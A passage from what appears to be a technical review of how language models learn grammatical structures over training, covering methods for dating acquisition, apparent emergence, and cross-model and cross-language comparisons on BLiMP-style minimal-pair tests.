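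A logistic curve also has only one rise, but real learning curves often pause partway. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) found that surprisal tends to level off for a while at the value expected from a word's frequency alone, which makes a single logistic curve unreliable, so it used a curve with two rises instead. The pause can also distort the date of acquisition. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, so a random guess has a surprisal of 15 bits, and one token in 1,024 is a certain word. A model that has learned only how common the word is gives it a surprisal of 10 bits. If the lowest surprisal the model ever reaches is 5 bits, the halfway point is also 10 bits, so the word counts as acquired before the model has learned anything about where it belongs in a sentence.

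A logistic curve also cannot describe accuracy that rises and then falls, as it did on one binding paradigm in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* (2026). Researchers can at least check how much a date depends on the halfway cutoff. *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026) reports dates for that cutoff and also the average of the dates for cutoffs from 0.50 to 0.95.

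### The breakpoint of a divergence

All of these rules date a level of success. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked instead for the onset of learning, the point at which a GPT-2 model first begins to treat two kinds of context differently. "The truck hadn't astounded" needs an object next, and "The truck hadn't fallen" does not. At the start of training, the model predicts almost the same next words after both. Jian and Manning measured how far its predictions move apart with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

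D(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(w) log [P(w) / M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log [Q(w) / M(w)]

P(w) and Q(w) are the probabilities of the next word w in the two contexts, M(w) is their average, and the sums run over the whole vocabulary. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. The onset, or breakpoint, is the step after which D stays at least 0.01 above its average over the first 30 steps:

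t = min{t : D(s) ≥ average of D over the first 30 steps + 0.01, for every s ≥ t}

An increase of 0.01 is small. If only two words could come next, with probabilities of 50% and 50% in one context and 62% and 38% in the other, D would be about 0.01 (using logarithms to base 2). The rule can therefore detect a change long before accuracy reaches 80%. D must stay above the cutoff, so a chance rise at a single checkpoint does not count. The value 0.01 is a convention, which Jian and Manning describe as a heuristic.

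The divergence shows only that the predictions differ, and they may differ in the wrong way or for the wrong reason. Jian and Manning compared relative clauses such as "The person that they sold the land to" with sentences such as "The person thinks that they sold the land to". The predictions diverged unexpectedly early because every sentence of the second kind contained "thinks", so the model could respond to that word without learning anything about relative clauses. The effect shrank when Jian and Manning used nine different verbs in place of "thinks". Minimal-pair scoring is at least based on which sentence the model should prefer.

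### Curves that begin below chance

An early checkpoint's accuracy can be far below 50%. Muckatira and colleagues report the average margin alongside accuracy, and their figures for determiner-noun agreement show that a model strongly prefers the ungrammatical sentences at first.

| Training step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average margin | -1.87 | -2.34 | -1.61 | -0.82 | +0.23 | +0.57 |
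| Accuracy | 21% | 17% | 28% | 44% | 70% | 72% |

Even with only 100 independent pairs, an accuracy of 17% would be more than six standard errors below chance, so the model has a consistent bias, perhaps towards words that are common in the training text. Evanson and colleagues' GPT-2 models, for example, favoured plural verbs early in training, so their accuracy rose sharply on pairs with a plural answer and fell on pairs with a singular one.

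Such curves make the onset hard to define. The margin starts to improve after step 200, but accuracy passes 50% only between steps 400 and 500. A rule that requires above-chance accuracy misses at least 200 steps of improvement. Jian and Manning cite this problem as one reason they prefer a divergence, which cannot go below zero.

Rules that use chance as the starting level have the same problem. For a curve that begins at 17% and ends at 90%, the halfway point is 53.5% if measured from the lowest point and 70% if measured from chance (50%). The first cutoff is based on the whole change, including the loss of the early bias, and the second only on the gain above chance.

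### Gradual change and sudden curves

A sharp rise in accuracy looks like sudden learning, but it may come from the way accuracy is defined. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, made this argument about claims that large models suddenly gain abilities that smaller ones lack. They first assume that a model's error in predicting each token falls smoothly as the number of parameters, N, grows. The probability of getting one token right is then

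p(N) = exp(-(N/c)^α), with c > 0 and α < 0

which also rises smoothly. If the test requires L correct tokens in a row, accuracy is roughly p(N)^L. With five tokens, raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 lifts accuracy from 3% to 17%, but another 0.2 lifts it to 59%. The steady improvement on single tokens looks like a sudden breakthrough on the whole answer.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 models. The sharp jumps disappeared when they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer. They also found that more than 92% of the abilities reported to emerge suddenly on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, did so under one of two measures. One required an exact match, and the other gave a point only if the correct option had the highest probability.

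Preference accuracy is a measure of this second kind, with two options and a threshold at a margin of zero. In the determiner-noun figures above, for example, the average margin rises by 0.73, then 0.79, then 1.05 between steps 200 and 500, while accuracy rises by 11, then 16, then 26 points. Accuracy speeds up more than the margin because many pairs cross zero at about the same time.

The rise looks sharper when the pairs are more similar. Suppose the average margin rises steadily in two paradigms, and the margins of individual pairs follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation of 1 in one paradigm and 4 in the other.

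| Average margin | -2 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, standard deviation 1 | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% |
| Accuracy, standard deviation 4 | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% |

The average preference changes at the same rate in both paradigms, but the one with similar pairs has the steeper curve and reaches 80% much sooner. BLiMP's templates produce similar pairs, which may make some of its curves look especially sudden.

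Margins and divergences can be used to check whether an improvement is an artifact of the threshold. Muckatira and colleagues found that margins generally rose over the same period as accuracy, so the improvement they dated was not an artifact. But an average margin cannot replace accuracy, because a minority of pairs with large margins can pull it up. In the paradigm on "there" with raising verbs, the average margin was +0.99 at step 300, when the model was right on only 52% of the pairs. The spread of the margins, or at least their median, would be more informative than the average margin or accuracy alone.

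Jian and Manning argue that their divergence avoids artificial steepness because it is a smooth measure. But it is not proportional to the difference between the probabilities. When two distributions are close together, doubling that difference roughly quadruples the divergence. In the two-word example, probabilities of 56% and 44% in the second context would give a divergence of about 0.003, compared with 0.01 for 62% and 38%. A steadily growing difference can therefore look flat at first and then seem to rise sharply.

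Some sudden changes remain under continuous measures. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that abilities never appear suddenly, and their argument concerned models of different sizes, not one model during training. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams and found that accuracy, the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score all improved only after the model's general prediction error fell below a certain level. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) found that runs differing only in their seeds can fall into separate groups, with and without a skill, even on a continuous measure. Averaging such runs makes sudden improvements look gradual if they happen at different steps.

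Judging whether learning was sudden requires the whole learning curve, because every rule for dating acquisition reduces the curve to one point. Curves for individual training runs are preferable, with margins shown as well as accuracy.

### Choosing the clock

A date of acquisition also needs a unit. Training steps are a misleading unit for comparing studies because batch sizes differ. In 100 steps, Evanson and colleagues' models processed about 0.8 million tokens, while Muckatira and colleagues' models processed about 10 million. Counting tokens removes this difference, but it counts repeated text the same as new text, and Evanson and colleagues' models went through their training text ten times.

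Choshen and colleagues measured training progress by perplexity, which is useful for comparing the order in which two models learn structures but does not show how much text they needed. In the study by Muckatira and colleagues, the average training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) fell from 7.59 at step 100 to 4.91 at step 600 and 4.00 at step 2,000. Perplexity therefore changed much more in the first 500 of these steps than in the next 1,400. The loss fell smoothly throughout, while scores on the paradigms improved at different times, so the loss alone did not show which structures a model was learning at a given point.

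### Checkpoint spacing

A date of acquisition cannot be more precise than the spacing of the checkpoints, whatever unit it is given in. If accuracy is 74% at step 400 and 84% at step 800, the model passed 80% somewhere between those steps. Drawing a straight line between the two points gives a more exact figure, but it assumes steady improvement, and a straight line drawn with steps on a logarithmic scale would give a different figure.

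Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss most of the learning. According to *CxMP* (2026), OLMo 2 models reach about 80% on BLiMP by roughly 50 billion tokens and improve by only one or two points after that. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026) used the Ettin family of models, whose checkpoints are 8 to 9 billion tokens apart. If an Ettin model learned at OLMo 2's pace, about six checkpoints would cover nearly all of its progress on BLiMP. For Pythia, the same study could choose 19 checkpoints at increasing intervals, so more of them fell early in training.

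Few checkpoints also mean many ties. With 67 paradigms and six possible dates, an average of 11 paradigms share each date, and the order of paradigms that share a date is unknown.

The slope of the curve limits precision as well. Uncertainty in accuracy becomes uncertainty in time:

uncertainty in date ≈ uncertainty in accuracy / slope of the curve

With 1,000 independent pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 2.5 points at an accuracy of 80% and 3 points at 61%. Paradigm A gains 10 points between steps 400 and 800, so an error of 2.5 points shifts its 80% date by about a quarter of a doubling in training. Paradigm B gains only 1 point over the same period. If its true accuracy were 3 points lower throughout, it would never reach the 60.8% cutoff used to date it to step 400.

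## Which structures come first, and whether different models agree

Choshen and colleagues compared models that differed in seed, size, design and training text to test whether the order of learning was just an accident of one training run. At similar stages of training, the models tended to be good and bad at the same structures. This does not show that they learn the structures at the same time, but it is strong evidence against a purely accidental order.

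### Comparing models by their 67 accuracies

Choshen and colleagues trained four "tiny" GPT-2 models with 4 layers, each from a different seed, and one standard small GPT-2 with 12 layers. They also trained two Transformer-XL models, with 4 and 18 layers, and stopped the larger one after 600,000 steps, while it was still poor at predicting text. All seven models learned from about 3 billion words of Wikipedia and books. Three more tiny GPT-2 models learned from web pages, film subtitles or news instead.

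To compare two models, they correlated the performance vectors, the lists of 67 accuracies that describe each checkpoint:

r = Σ (aₚ - ā)(bₚ - b̄) / √(Σ (aₚ - ā)² × Σ (bₚ - b̄)²)

Here aₚ and bₚ are the two models' accuracies on paradigm p, and ā and b̄ are their averages over all paradigms. The correlation is high if both models do better than their own average on the same paradigms, even if one is more accurate overall.

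Before training, the correlation between tiny models with different seeds was 0. It was already high after 5,000 to 10,000 steps, when the models still predicted text badly, and it stayed high. The choice of training text made more difference than the seed, but its effect shrank as training went on.

At equal perplexity, the correlation between the tiny and small GPT-2 was above 0.9 throughout training. Transformer-XL couldn't be compared in the same way because it has a different vocabulary, but its curves looked broadly similar, except that it never improved on determiner-noun agreement.

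The two sizes of GPT-2 also tended to get the same individual pairs right. Choshen and colleagues measured this with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

The average kappa was 0.83. If two models are each right on 67% of pairs, they would agree on about 56% by chance, so a kappa of 0.83 means they agree on about 92%. Only two paradigms had a kappa as low as 0.5 to 0.6. Differences in difficulty between paradigms therefore don't fully explain the agreement, although the words in a pair could also make it easy for any model trained on the same text.

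The correlation with finished models from other developers was lower, at 0.6 to 0.8. The tiny GPT-2 was more similar to an LSTM than to Transformer-XL, and least similar to the large GPT-2, even though the two GPT-2 models share a design. Training text could have explained this, because the tiny GPT-2 and the LSTM had learned from Wikipedia and the large GPT-2 from web pages. But when Choshen and colleagues trained a tiny GPT-2 on web pages, the large GPT-2 was still the least similar to it.

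Overall accuracy did predict how similar two models were. Choshen and colleagues compared fixed checkpoints of the small GPT-2 with the tiny model throughout its training. For each checkpoint, the correlation rose until the tiny model reached about the same average accuracy, peaked above 0.9, and then fell as the tiny model became more accurate. They conclude that learning is approximately one-dimensional, meaning that all the models learn the paradigms in roughly the same order, though some learn faster or get further. A model's average accuracy would then be enough to predict which paradigms it has learned.

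Results from fully trained models fit this account. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP scores from 25 papers and found that models ranked in much the same order across phenomena. For example, a model that beats another on agreement usually beats it on islands too. If models specialised in different parts of grammar, the rankings would differ.

### Similar accuracy without similar timing

The correlation that Choshen and colleagues describe as a consistent order of learning compares models' accuracies at one checkpoint, so it does not measure when each model learned anything. Two models can have a similar order of accuracy across paradigms because some paradigms are easier at every stage. In this invented example, the models have the same average accuracy at all three checkpoints.

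| Paradigm | Model X: start | Middle | End | Model Y: start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 89% | 97% | 98% | 89% | 90% | 98% |
| B | 74% | 75% | 83% | 74% | 82% | 83% |
| C | 59% | 60% | 68% | 59% | 67% | 68% |
| D | 44% | 52% | 53% | 44% | 45% | 53% |

The correlation between models X and Y is 1 at the start, 0.92 in the middle and 1 at the end. Yet model X makes nearly all its progress on paradigms A and D in the first half of training and on B and C in the second, while model Y does the opposite. The correlation stays high despite this difference in timing because the lasting differences between the paradigms are so large.

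Acquisition times would reveal a difference in the order in which two models learn, as would correlating their improvements from one checkpoint to the next. Between the start and the middle of training, model X gains 8, 1, 1 and 8 points on the four tests and model Y gains 1, 8, 8 and 1, a correlation of -1. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* uses this second method to compare different tests within one model. It is the better method for studying the order of learning, though improvements between neighbouring checkpoints are small and therefore noisy.

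Choshen and colleagues have some evidence about timing. They plotted the GPT-2 models' accuracy on individual paradigms against perplexity and judged by eye that the curves lay close together, but they did not calculate acquisition dates. Evanson and colleagues ranked acquisition dates in their 48 GPT-2 runs and found a largely consistent order across seeds.

### Comparisons with simpler models and with people

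Neural networks apparently share tendencies that a 5-gram model lacks, which counts against the idea that the sentences themselves make the same paradigms easy for any model. Choshen and colleagues compared the tiny GPT-2 with two 5-gram models, one trained on the same Wikipedia text and books as the GPT-2 models and the other on news. Neither 5-gram model correlated especially well with the tiny GPT-2 when their average accuracies matched, and the correlation did not peak at that point in training.

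They then used simpler models to work out what the tiny GPT-2 relies on at each stage. They built a "bag-of-words" version, which averages over all the preceding words, ignoring their order, and a second version that averages over only the last five. They also trained models on single word frequencies and on sequences of two to five words.

At the start of training, the tiny GPT-2's profile was strongly correlated with that of the word-frequency model, but the correlation soon dropped. A bias towards common words is enough to solve some BLiMP paradigms. The frequency model was right on every pair in seven paradigms, on 98.1% of the pairs in another, and on none in eight more. GPT-2 did well from the start on six of the eight paradigms that the frequency model solves, so early success on one of them is poor evidence that a model has learned grammar. But GPT-2 also did well from the start on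 four of the eight paradigms where the frequency model got every pair wrong.

Early in training, GPT-2 was more similar to both bag-of-words models than to the n-gram models. Later it was closer to the n-gram models, which take word order into account. The match with n-gram models also weakened in time, and the five-word version fell well behind the version with unlimited context. Choshen and colleagues infer that the model first relies on which words came before, then on the order of nearby words, and later on more distant context. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence is indirect, because two models can do well on the same paradigms for different reasons.

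Neither sentence length nor syntactic depth (the number of levels in a sentence's structure) predicted well which paradigms were hard for GPT-2, although depth became the better predictor during training.

The correlation with human accuracy rose as the model improved but levelled off below 0.5, so less than a quarter of the variation in the model's accuracy is associated with variation in people's. Part of the mismatch may be noise, because the human figures come from only five pairs per paradigm. But the finished neural models all correlated better with the tiny GPT-2 than people did, so the features that make a contrast easy for a neural network partly differ from those that make it easy for a person. The people tested were adults, so the comparison doesn't show which structures children learn first.

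### Dates in training tokens

More recent studies with public checkpoints measure when learning happens by the number of training tokens. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) followed subject-verb agreement in three models with about a billion parameters each. They used accuracy to find checkpoints at which the models' internal features changed. They scored only sentence pairs that start the same way and then differ in a single token that makes one right and the other wrong.

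*CxMP* tested the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 on BLiMP as a whole and on the meaning of constructions. The first two rows of the table come from Muckatira and colleagues' single run of a 60-million-parameter model, with steps converted to tokens.

| Model | Test | Change in accuracy | Training tokens | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Llama-type model | Subject-verb agreement, unseen phrases | Reaches 80% | About 60 million | Muckatira and colleagues |
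| Small Llama-type model | "There" with raising verbs, unseen phrases | Reaches 80% | About 140 million | Muckatira and colleagues |
| Pythia-1B | Subject-verb agreement | Near 50% to above 90% | 128 million to 4 billion | Bayazit and colleagues |
| OLMo-1B | Subject-verb agreement | First rise, second rise, levelling off | 2 billion, 4 billion, about 33 billion | Bayazit and colleagues |
| BLOOM-1B | Agreement in several languages | Jump, then levelling off | 6 billion, 55 billion | Bayazit and colleagues |
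| OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) | All of BLiMP | About 80%, close to its plateau | By about 50 billion | *CxMP* |
| OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) | Meaning of constructions | Gradual rise | From about 10 billion to the end | *CxMP* |

Pythia-1B learned most of what it would learn about agreement in just over 1% of its training run. This was well within the first fifth of training, the period that earlier studies reported for masked models.

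Models learn similar contrasts after very different amounts of training text. The smallest model reached 80% on subject-verb agreement after about 60 million tokens, while Pythia-1B was still near chance after 128 million. Batch size is a likely reason. Pythia updates its parameters once every 2.1 million tokens, so it had made only about 60 updates by then, while the small model had made about 600. Counting tokens therefore makes models with large batches look slow very early in training, just as counting steps makes them look fast.

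OLMo-1B's later dates are also hard to interpret, because a model with fewer early checkpoints can appear to learn later than it did. Bayazit and colleagues chose Pythia for studying early learning because it has so many. They picked the dates in the table from the shape of the curves, without a fixed threshold, so a difference between 2 billion tokens in one model and 4 billion in another may mean little. The order of events within a single model is more reliable.

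### Early, middle and late structures

Agreement between neighbouring words comes early in most of this evidence. In the run by Muckatira and colleagues, subject-verb agreement reached 80% accuracy before determiner-noun agreement, irregular participles and "there" with raising verbs, as in "There seemed to be a problem". Choshen and colleagues found that BLiMP's morphology paradigms, which cover agreement and irregular forms, improved gradually along similar curves and ended at a median accuracy of 85%.

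Agreement across intervening words comes somewhat later. Pythia-1B's accuracy had a smaller bend at about 1 billion tokens, where Bayazit and colleagues think the model was learning agreement with irregular plurals such as "women". By 4 billion tokens, it had improved on sentences where a clause containing an attractor separates the subject from the verb. One would expect this order from a model that first uses neighbouring words and later learns to use more distant ones. But Pythia has no checkpoints between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens, so the gap between the two changes could be shorter than it seems.

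Binding, negative polarity items, quantifiers and islands make up most of the late group. Choshen and colleagues found that the tiny GPT-2 stayed close to chance on binding and on control and raising, both of which BLiMP places on the border between syntax and semantics. Among the finished models that Graichen and colleagues reviewed, median accuracy was above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for binding, argument structure, negative polarity items, control and raising, quantifiers and islands. Ellipsis was an exception. Several models matched or beat people on it, but BLiMP tests only a few forms of ellipsis, with errors that may be easy to detect.

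A low final score does not prove slow learning, so the paradigms in the "late" group were not necessarily learned late. Accuracy on a paradigm can improve early and then stop at 62%. It may also start high, fall, or remain below chance for the whole run, as it does for some of these paradigms. For many in the group, the evidence shows only that they are hard for models.

The studies disagree even about the early group:

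- In the run by Muckatira and colleagues, the order of determiner-noun and subject-verb agreement depended on the threshold.
- Transformer-XL learned other structures without ever improving on determiner-noun agreement.
- "There" with raising verbs belongs to a field that stayed near chance in the tiny GPT-2, yet the even more briefly trained Llama-type model reached 80% on one of its paradigms.

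This is partly due to BLiMP's categories. Choshen and colleagues sorted the tiny model's learning curves into ten clusters by shape. The clusters often mixed several phenomena, and few phenomena had a typical curve of their own. Statements such as "agreement comes before binding" are fairly safe as averages, but a precise order of all 12 phenomena would depend too much on which paradigms represented each one.

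### Grammatical form before meaning

Choosing the grammatical sentence doesn't require a model to understand it. *CxMP* tests understanding with nine constructions, patterns that carry their own meaning. From "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma", for example, a reader can infer that helping Emma would be harder. The model scores each test sentence twice, once followed by a correct statement and once by an incorrect one, and should score the correct version higher. People chose the expected statement for 96.65% of the items by majority vote.

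OLMo 2 kept improving on constructions until the end of its training, long after its BLiMP score had levelled off. Along the way, it went through a phase of using shortcuts. At first, swapping the two people in a sentence made little difference to accuracy, because the model was guessing. The difference then grew, as if the model were picking the nearest name or the person usually associated with the verb, and shrank again as accuracy rose.

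*Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* found the same sequence in Pythia-12B with "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". It also tested whether the model knew where these phrases can occur. For example, "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" is wrong because "let alone" needs a negative such as "couldn't". Accuracy on form peaked early, as it did on BLiMP, but accuracy on meaning rose above chance only well after BLiMP accuracy had levelled off. Improvements in meaning were almost uncorrelated with improvements in form or on BLiMP, but correlated moderately (0.48) with improvements on a test of knowledge about physical relations between objects.

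The rarity of these phrases cannot explain the delay on its own, because the model could learn each phrase's form and meaning from the same examples. The delay might arise because the tests of meaning are harder. They require a model to interpret two sentences and know something about rocks or coats, whereas it can detect many errors of form from a few words. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* found understanding in some models with only about 400 million parameters, fewer than earlier tests had suggested were needed, and attributes this to better test items. Future tests may therefore detect understanding even earlier.

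Model size also matters. Among fully trained Pythia models, accuracy on most *CxMP* constructions began to rise only at about 1.4 billion parameters. Models trained on amounts of text comparable to a child's stayed near chance in both studies. Small models may therefore never learn the meanings tested, rather than learning them late.

### Chinese, Japanese and Romanian

English is an odd basis for a general order, since so many of the models' early successes in it involve a single ending, the "-s" on verbs and nouns. Chinese verbs don't agree with their subjects. *A Systematic Assessment of Language Models with Linguistic Minimal Pairs in Chinese* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZhoBLiMP, a Chinese counterpart to BLiMP with 118 paradigms, and reports that anaphors (words such as "himself"), quantifiers and ellipsis were hard even for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

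Quantifiers are hard in English too. The other two are surprising because fully trained models do well on anaphor agreement and ellipsis in BLiMP. The most likely explanation is that the two benchmarks test different things under the same names. In English, for instance, anaphor agreement mostly requires matching "themselves" to a plural noun.

Scoring further complicates the comparison because the two sentences in a Chinese pair can have different lengths, and the sum and average of the log-probabilities are both biased by sentence length. Liu and colleagues propose dividing the sum by an amount that grows more slowly than the length. This reduced the bias in Chinese, Japanese and English tests.

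Even so, many Chinese contrasts are easy for models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026), a study of how models learn to translate, needed simple grammar tests in several languages, so it kept 55 Chinese paradigms on which Liu and colleagues' own Pythia models had scored above 85%. For Japanese, it kept tests of argument structure, morphology, nominal structure and ellipsis, and left out long-range dependencies, on which models had scored as low as 17%. Long distance seems to cause trouble in both Japanese and English, but these scores come from finished models, so they don't show when in training the models learned each structure.

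Agreement itself is easy for models in many languages. Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025), in *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, made agreement pairs for 101 languages from parsed text. On the European languages among them, small models with 125 million parameters averaged 95.8%. The multilingual BLOOM-1B improved on this test at the same point in every language, after about 6 billion tokens, although Bayazit and colleagues report that the size of the jump differed between languages such as English and Arabic. The review by Graichen and colleagues also found broader differences between languages outside the benchmarks. Accuracy rose by about 7 points for each step up a scale of how much digital text and software a language has, with the structure and type of model held constant.

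The speed at which models learn grammar does not appear to depend heavily on natural word order. *Can Language Models Learn Typologically Implausible Languages?* (2025) altered the word order of English and Japanese text to create languages unlike those people speak, and trained GPT-2 and a masked model on them. Models trained on ordinary English and Japanese learned grammar at a similar pace to those trained on the altered text, or slightly faster. The order in which models learn individual structures could still differ, even where the overall pace is similar.

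Romanian provides the best evidence of a different order. For *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 493 pairs covering 50 phenomena and had at least 50 native speakers judge each pair. They then added 5,942 validated pairs written with a language model's help. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-BERT, which combines causal and masked training, on captions from children's videos. The table compares some of their results with those of RoGPT2, a Romanian GPT-2 trained on far more text.

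| Domain | GPT-2, 1M words | GPT-2, 10M words | GPT-BERT, 1M words | GPT-BERT, 10M words | RoGPT2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mood (such as the subjunctive) | 75.7% | 82.6% | 79.9% | 81.4% | 96.8% |
| Clitics (short pronouns beside the verb) | 68.9% | 77.6% | 77.2% | 79.2% | 92.9% |
| Word order | 67.4% | 76.2% | 69.8% | 76.5% | 91.9% |
| Null subjects (leaving out a pronoun) | 57.7% | 74.4% | 79.8% | 84.3% | 99.2% |
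| Negation | 53.9% | 71.7% | 65.5% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Agreement | 54.7% | 65.2% | 58.7% | 67.5% | 95.5% |
| Binding | 53.7% | 58.5% | 49.7% | 59.6% | 88.6% |

Binding is the weakest domain after 10 million words, as in English. Agreement is well behind mood, clitics and word order in the small models but ahead of clitics and word order in RoGPT2, so the order of difficulty is not the same at every stage.

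Romanian agreement involves gender and case as well as number and person, so a model may need more text to learn all the forms. Missing vocabulary could also be responsible, since a million words of captions contain only 58.7% of the distinct words in the test. The change in order is suggestive but not conclusive, because each column shows a finished model rather than a stage in one model's training, and RoGPT2 learned from different kinds of text.

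Popa and colleagues also checked whether the larger corpus helped only because it gave the models more training steps. They trained the models with 1 million words for as many steps as those with 10 million. The models with the larger corpus still scored higher, by 10.1 points for GPT-2 and 6.7 for GPT-BERT, so extra steps on the same text did not make up for having less of it. Across 15 corpus sizes, from 100,000 to 8.2 million words, accuracy rose by about 9 points for each tenfold increase in text.

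In the Romanian test, GPT-2 and GPT-BERT agreed more closely when trained on more data. The correlation between their accuracies across all ten domains was 0.68 after training on 1 million words and 0.90 after 10 million. They differed most on null subjects, where GPT-BERT was 22 points ahead with the smaller corpus and 10 points ahead with the larger one. In Choshen and colleagues' study, English models trained on different texts also became more alike as training continued, so the part of any order based on the first few million words is the least likely to apply to another model.

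## Structures whose accuracy falls, swings or stays below chance

It is easiest to date the acquisition of a structure when accuracy rises and then stays up. In *Fifty shapes of BLiMP*, Bunzeck and Zarrieß (2024) examined the learning curves of ten models on each paradigm, and about a quarter of the curves did not follow this pattern.

### Nine shapes of learning curve

Bunzeck and Zarrieß compared ten models. They trained four small ones with the Llama architecture on BabyLM text, a mixture of speech to children, adult conversation, film dialogue, books and Wikipedia. Two of these have 3 million parameters and two have 11 million. At each size, one trained on 10 million tokens and the other on 100 million. These four finished with BLiMP scores between 64% and 71%. The other six were Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which finished between 65% and 82%. Every model had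 19 checkpoints from a single epoch, ten of them in the first tenth of training. There are 670 curves, one for each model on each of the 67 paradigms.

They sorted the curves into nine shapes and called four of them well-behaved.

| Shape | Course of accuracy | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | Rises fast at first, then levels off | Well-behaved |
| S | Stays flat, rises quickly, levels off | Well-behaved |
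| U | Starts at a medium level, dips, rises quickly, levels off | Well-behaved |
| Stable | Hardly changes | Well-behaved |
| Inverse U | Peaks, falls, levels off | Ill-behaved |
| Reversed U | Dips and levels off lower than it was before | Ill-behaved |
| Reversed S | Starts high, falls quickly, never recovers | Ill-behaved |
| Reversed power law | Falls towards the end of training | Ill-behaved |
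| Oscillating | Keeps moving up and down | Ill-behaved |

The two families had these shares:

| Shape | Llama models | Pythia models |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 33.2% | 45.8% |
| S | 12.3% | 13.2% |
| U | 12.3% | 4.0% |
| Stable | 14.9% | 14.7% |
| All ill-behaved shapes | 27.2% | 22.4% |

Larger models had smoother curves. In the Pythia models with at least 160 million parameters, more than half the curves followed a power law and 15% to 20% were ill-behaved. The smallest Pythia model had no power-law curves, and nearly half of its curves were S-shaped. Bunzeck and Zarrieß suggest that it started learning late because the web text it was trained on was of lower quality than BabyLM's.

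However, the checkpoints make the two families hard to compare. A tenth of training is 1 million tokens for two of the Llama models and about 30 billion for Pythia. A dip that lasted a few million tokens would show up in a Llama curve but would end before Pythia's first checkpoint. This could explain part of the difference in U-shaped curves.

The shares are also rough because Bunzeck and Zarrieß assigned the shapes by eye, aided by a fifth-degree polynomial fitted to each curve, which can change direction up to four times and so may follow noise. They also give two cutoffs for the standard deviation of a stable curve, 0.2 in one place and 0.02 elsewhere. The first must be a mistake, since even a steady climb from 50% to 90% has a standard deviation of only about 0.12. The second is barely above the sampling noise of 0.016 for a model that guesses on 1,000 independent pairs, so some curves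 labelled "oscillating" may come from models that are just guessing. They report only one run of each model, so the shares don't show how often a shape would recur with another seed.

"Ill-behaved" does not mean "not learned", either. A paradigm that stays at 30% throughout training has a stable curve, and so counts as well-behaved.

However, Choshen and colleagues also found a group of paradigms on which their tiny GPT-2's accuracy dropped to nearly zero during training.

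### Paradigms that move in opposite directions

An average over a phenomenon can hide a fall in accuracy on one of its paradigms. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, almost all the paradigms on negative polarity items reached their highest accuracy in the last few checkpoints. The exception was the paradigm with pairs such as "Only Bill would ever complain" and "Even Bill would ever complain", where accuracy peaked in the first tenth of training and then fell. On the same paradigm, the OPT model trained by Manna and colleagues went from preferring the wrong sentences to preferring the right ones. The test sentences alone therefore can't explain the fall in Pythia.

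Bunzeck and Zarrieß found the most marked divergence in filler-gap dependencies, subject-verb agreement and binding. In the smaller models, some curves within a phenomenon were almost mirror images. A single bias could produce this pattern. Suppose that a model's knowledge of gaps adds g to the margin of every filler-gap pair, and that a general liking for the word "that" adds b when "that" is correct and subtracts b when it is wrong:

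average margin without a gap = g + b

average margin with a gap = g - b

The invented values below assume that the margins of individual pairs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.

| Stage | g | b | Accuracy without a gap | Accuracy with a gap | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 2 | 89% | 23% | 56% |
| End | 2.5 | 1 | 96% | 77% | 87% |

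Accuracy on pairs with a gap falls from 50% to 23%, even though the model learns something about gaps over the same period. The average accuracy rises steadily, which hides this fall. If the bias b is equally strong in both paradigms, averaging their margins cancels it and leaves g, a better measure of what the model has learned about gaps.

Manna and colleagues' model fits the middle row. It soon preferred "that" to "who" or "what" in all four paradigms, although "that" is correct in only two of them. They note that "that" is about ten times as common after a verb as those words are. The models of Evanson and colleagues showed the same kind of bias within a single test, where they preferred plural verbs early in training even when the singular was correct.

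### What accuracy below chance means

A model that had learned nothing to distinguish the two sentences of a pair would score about 50%. A much lower score means it systematically prefers the ungrammatical sentence. *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models* reports 20.9% for a GPT-2 model on a paradigm about where "only" must appear to license "ever". That is 18 standard errors below chance if the pairs are independent, so the model's probabilities clearly depend on some difference between the sentences.

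That difference need not be grammatical. Choshen and colleagues' word-frequency model scored 0% on eight paradigms because it preferred common words. Their tiny GPT-2 also started at 0% on three of these eight and then improved.

A model that scores 50% may still have a preference, because it could consistently choose the right sentence in half the pairs and the wrong one in the rest.

More training text and larger models remove some of these wrong preferences, but not all. The table shows four of the hardest paradigms from *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*.

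| Paradigm | GPT-2, 100 million tokens | GPT-2, 10 billion tokens | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | Llama 3, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of "only" with "ever" | 20.9% | 57.8% | 63.2% | 63.8% |
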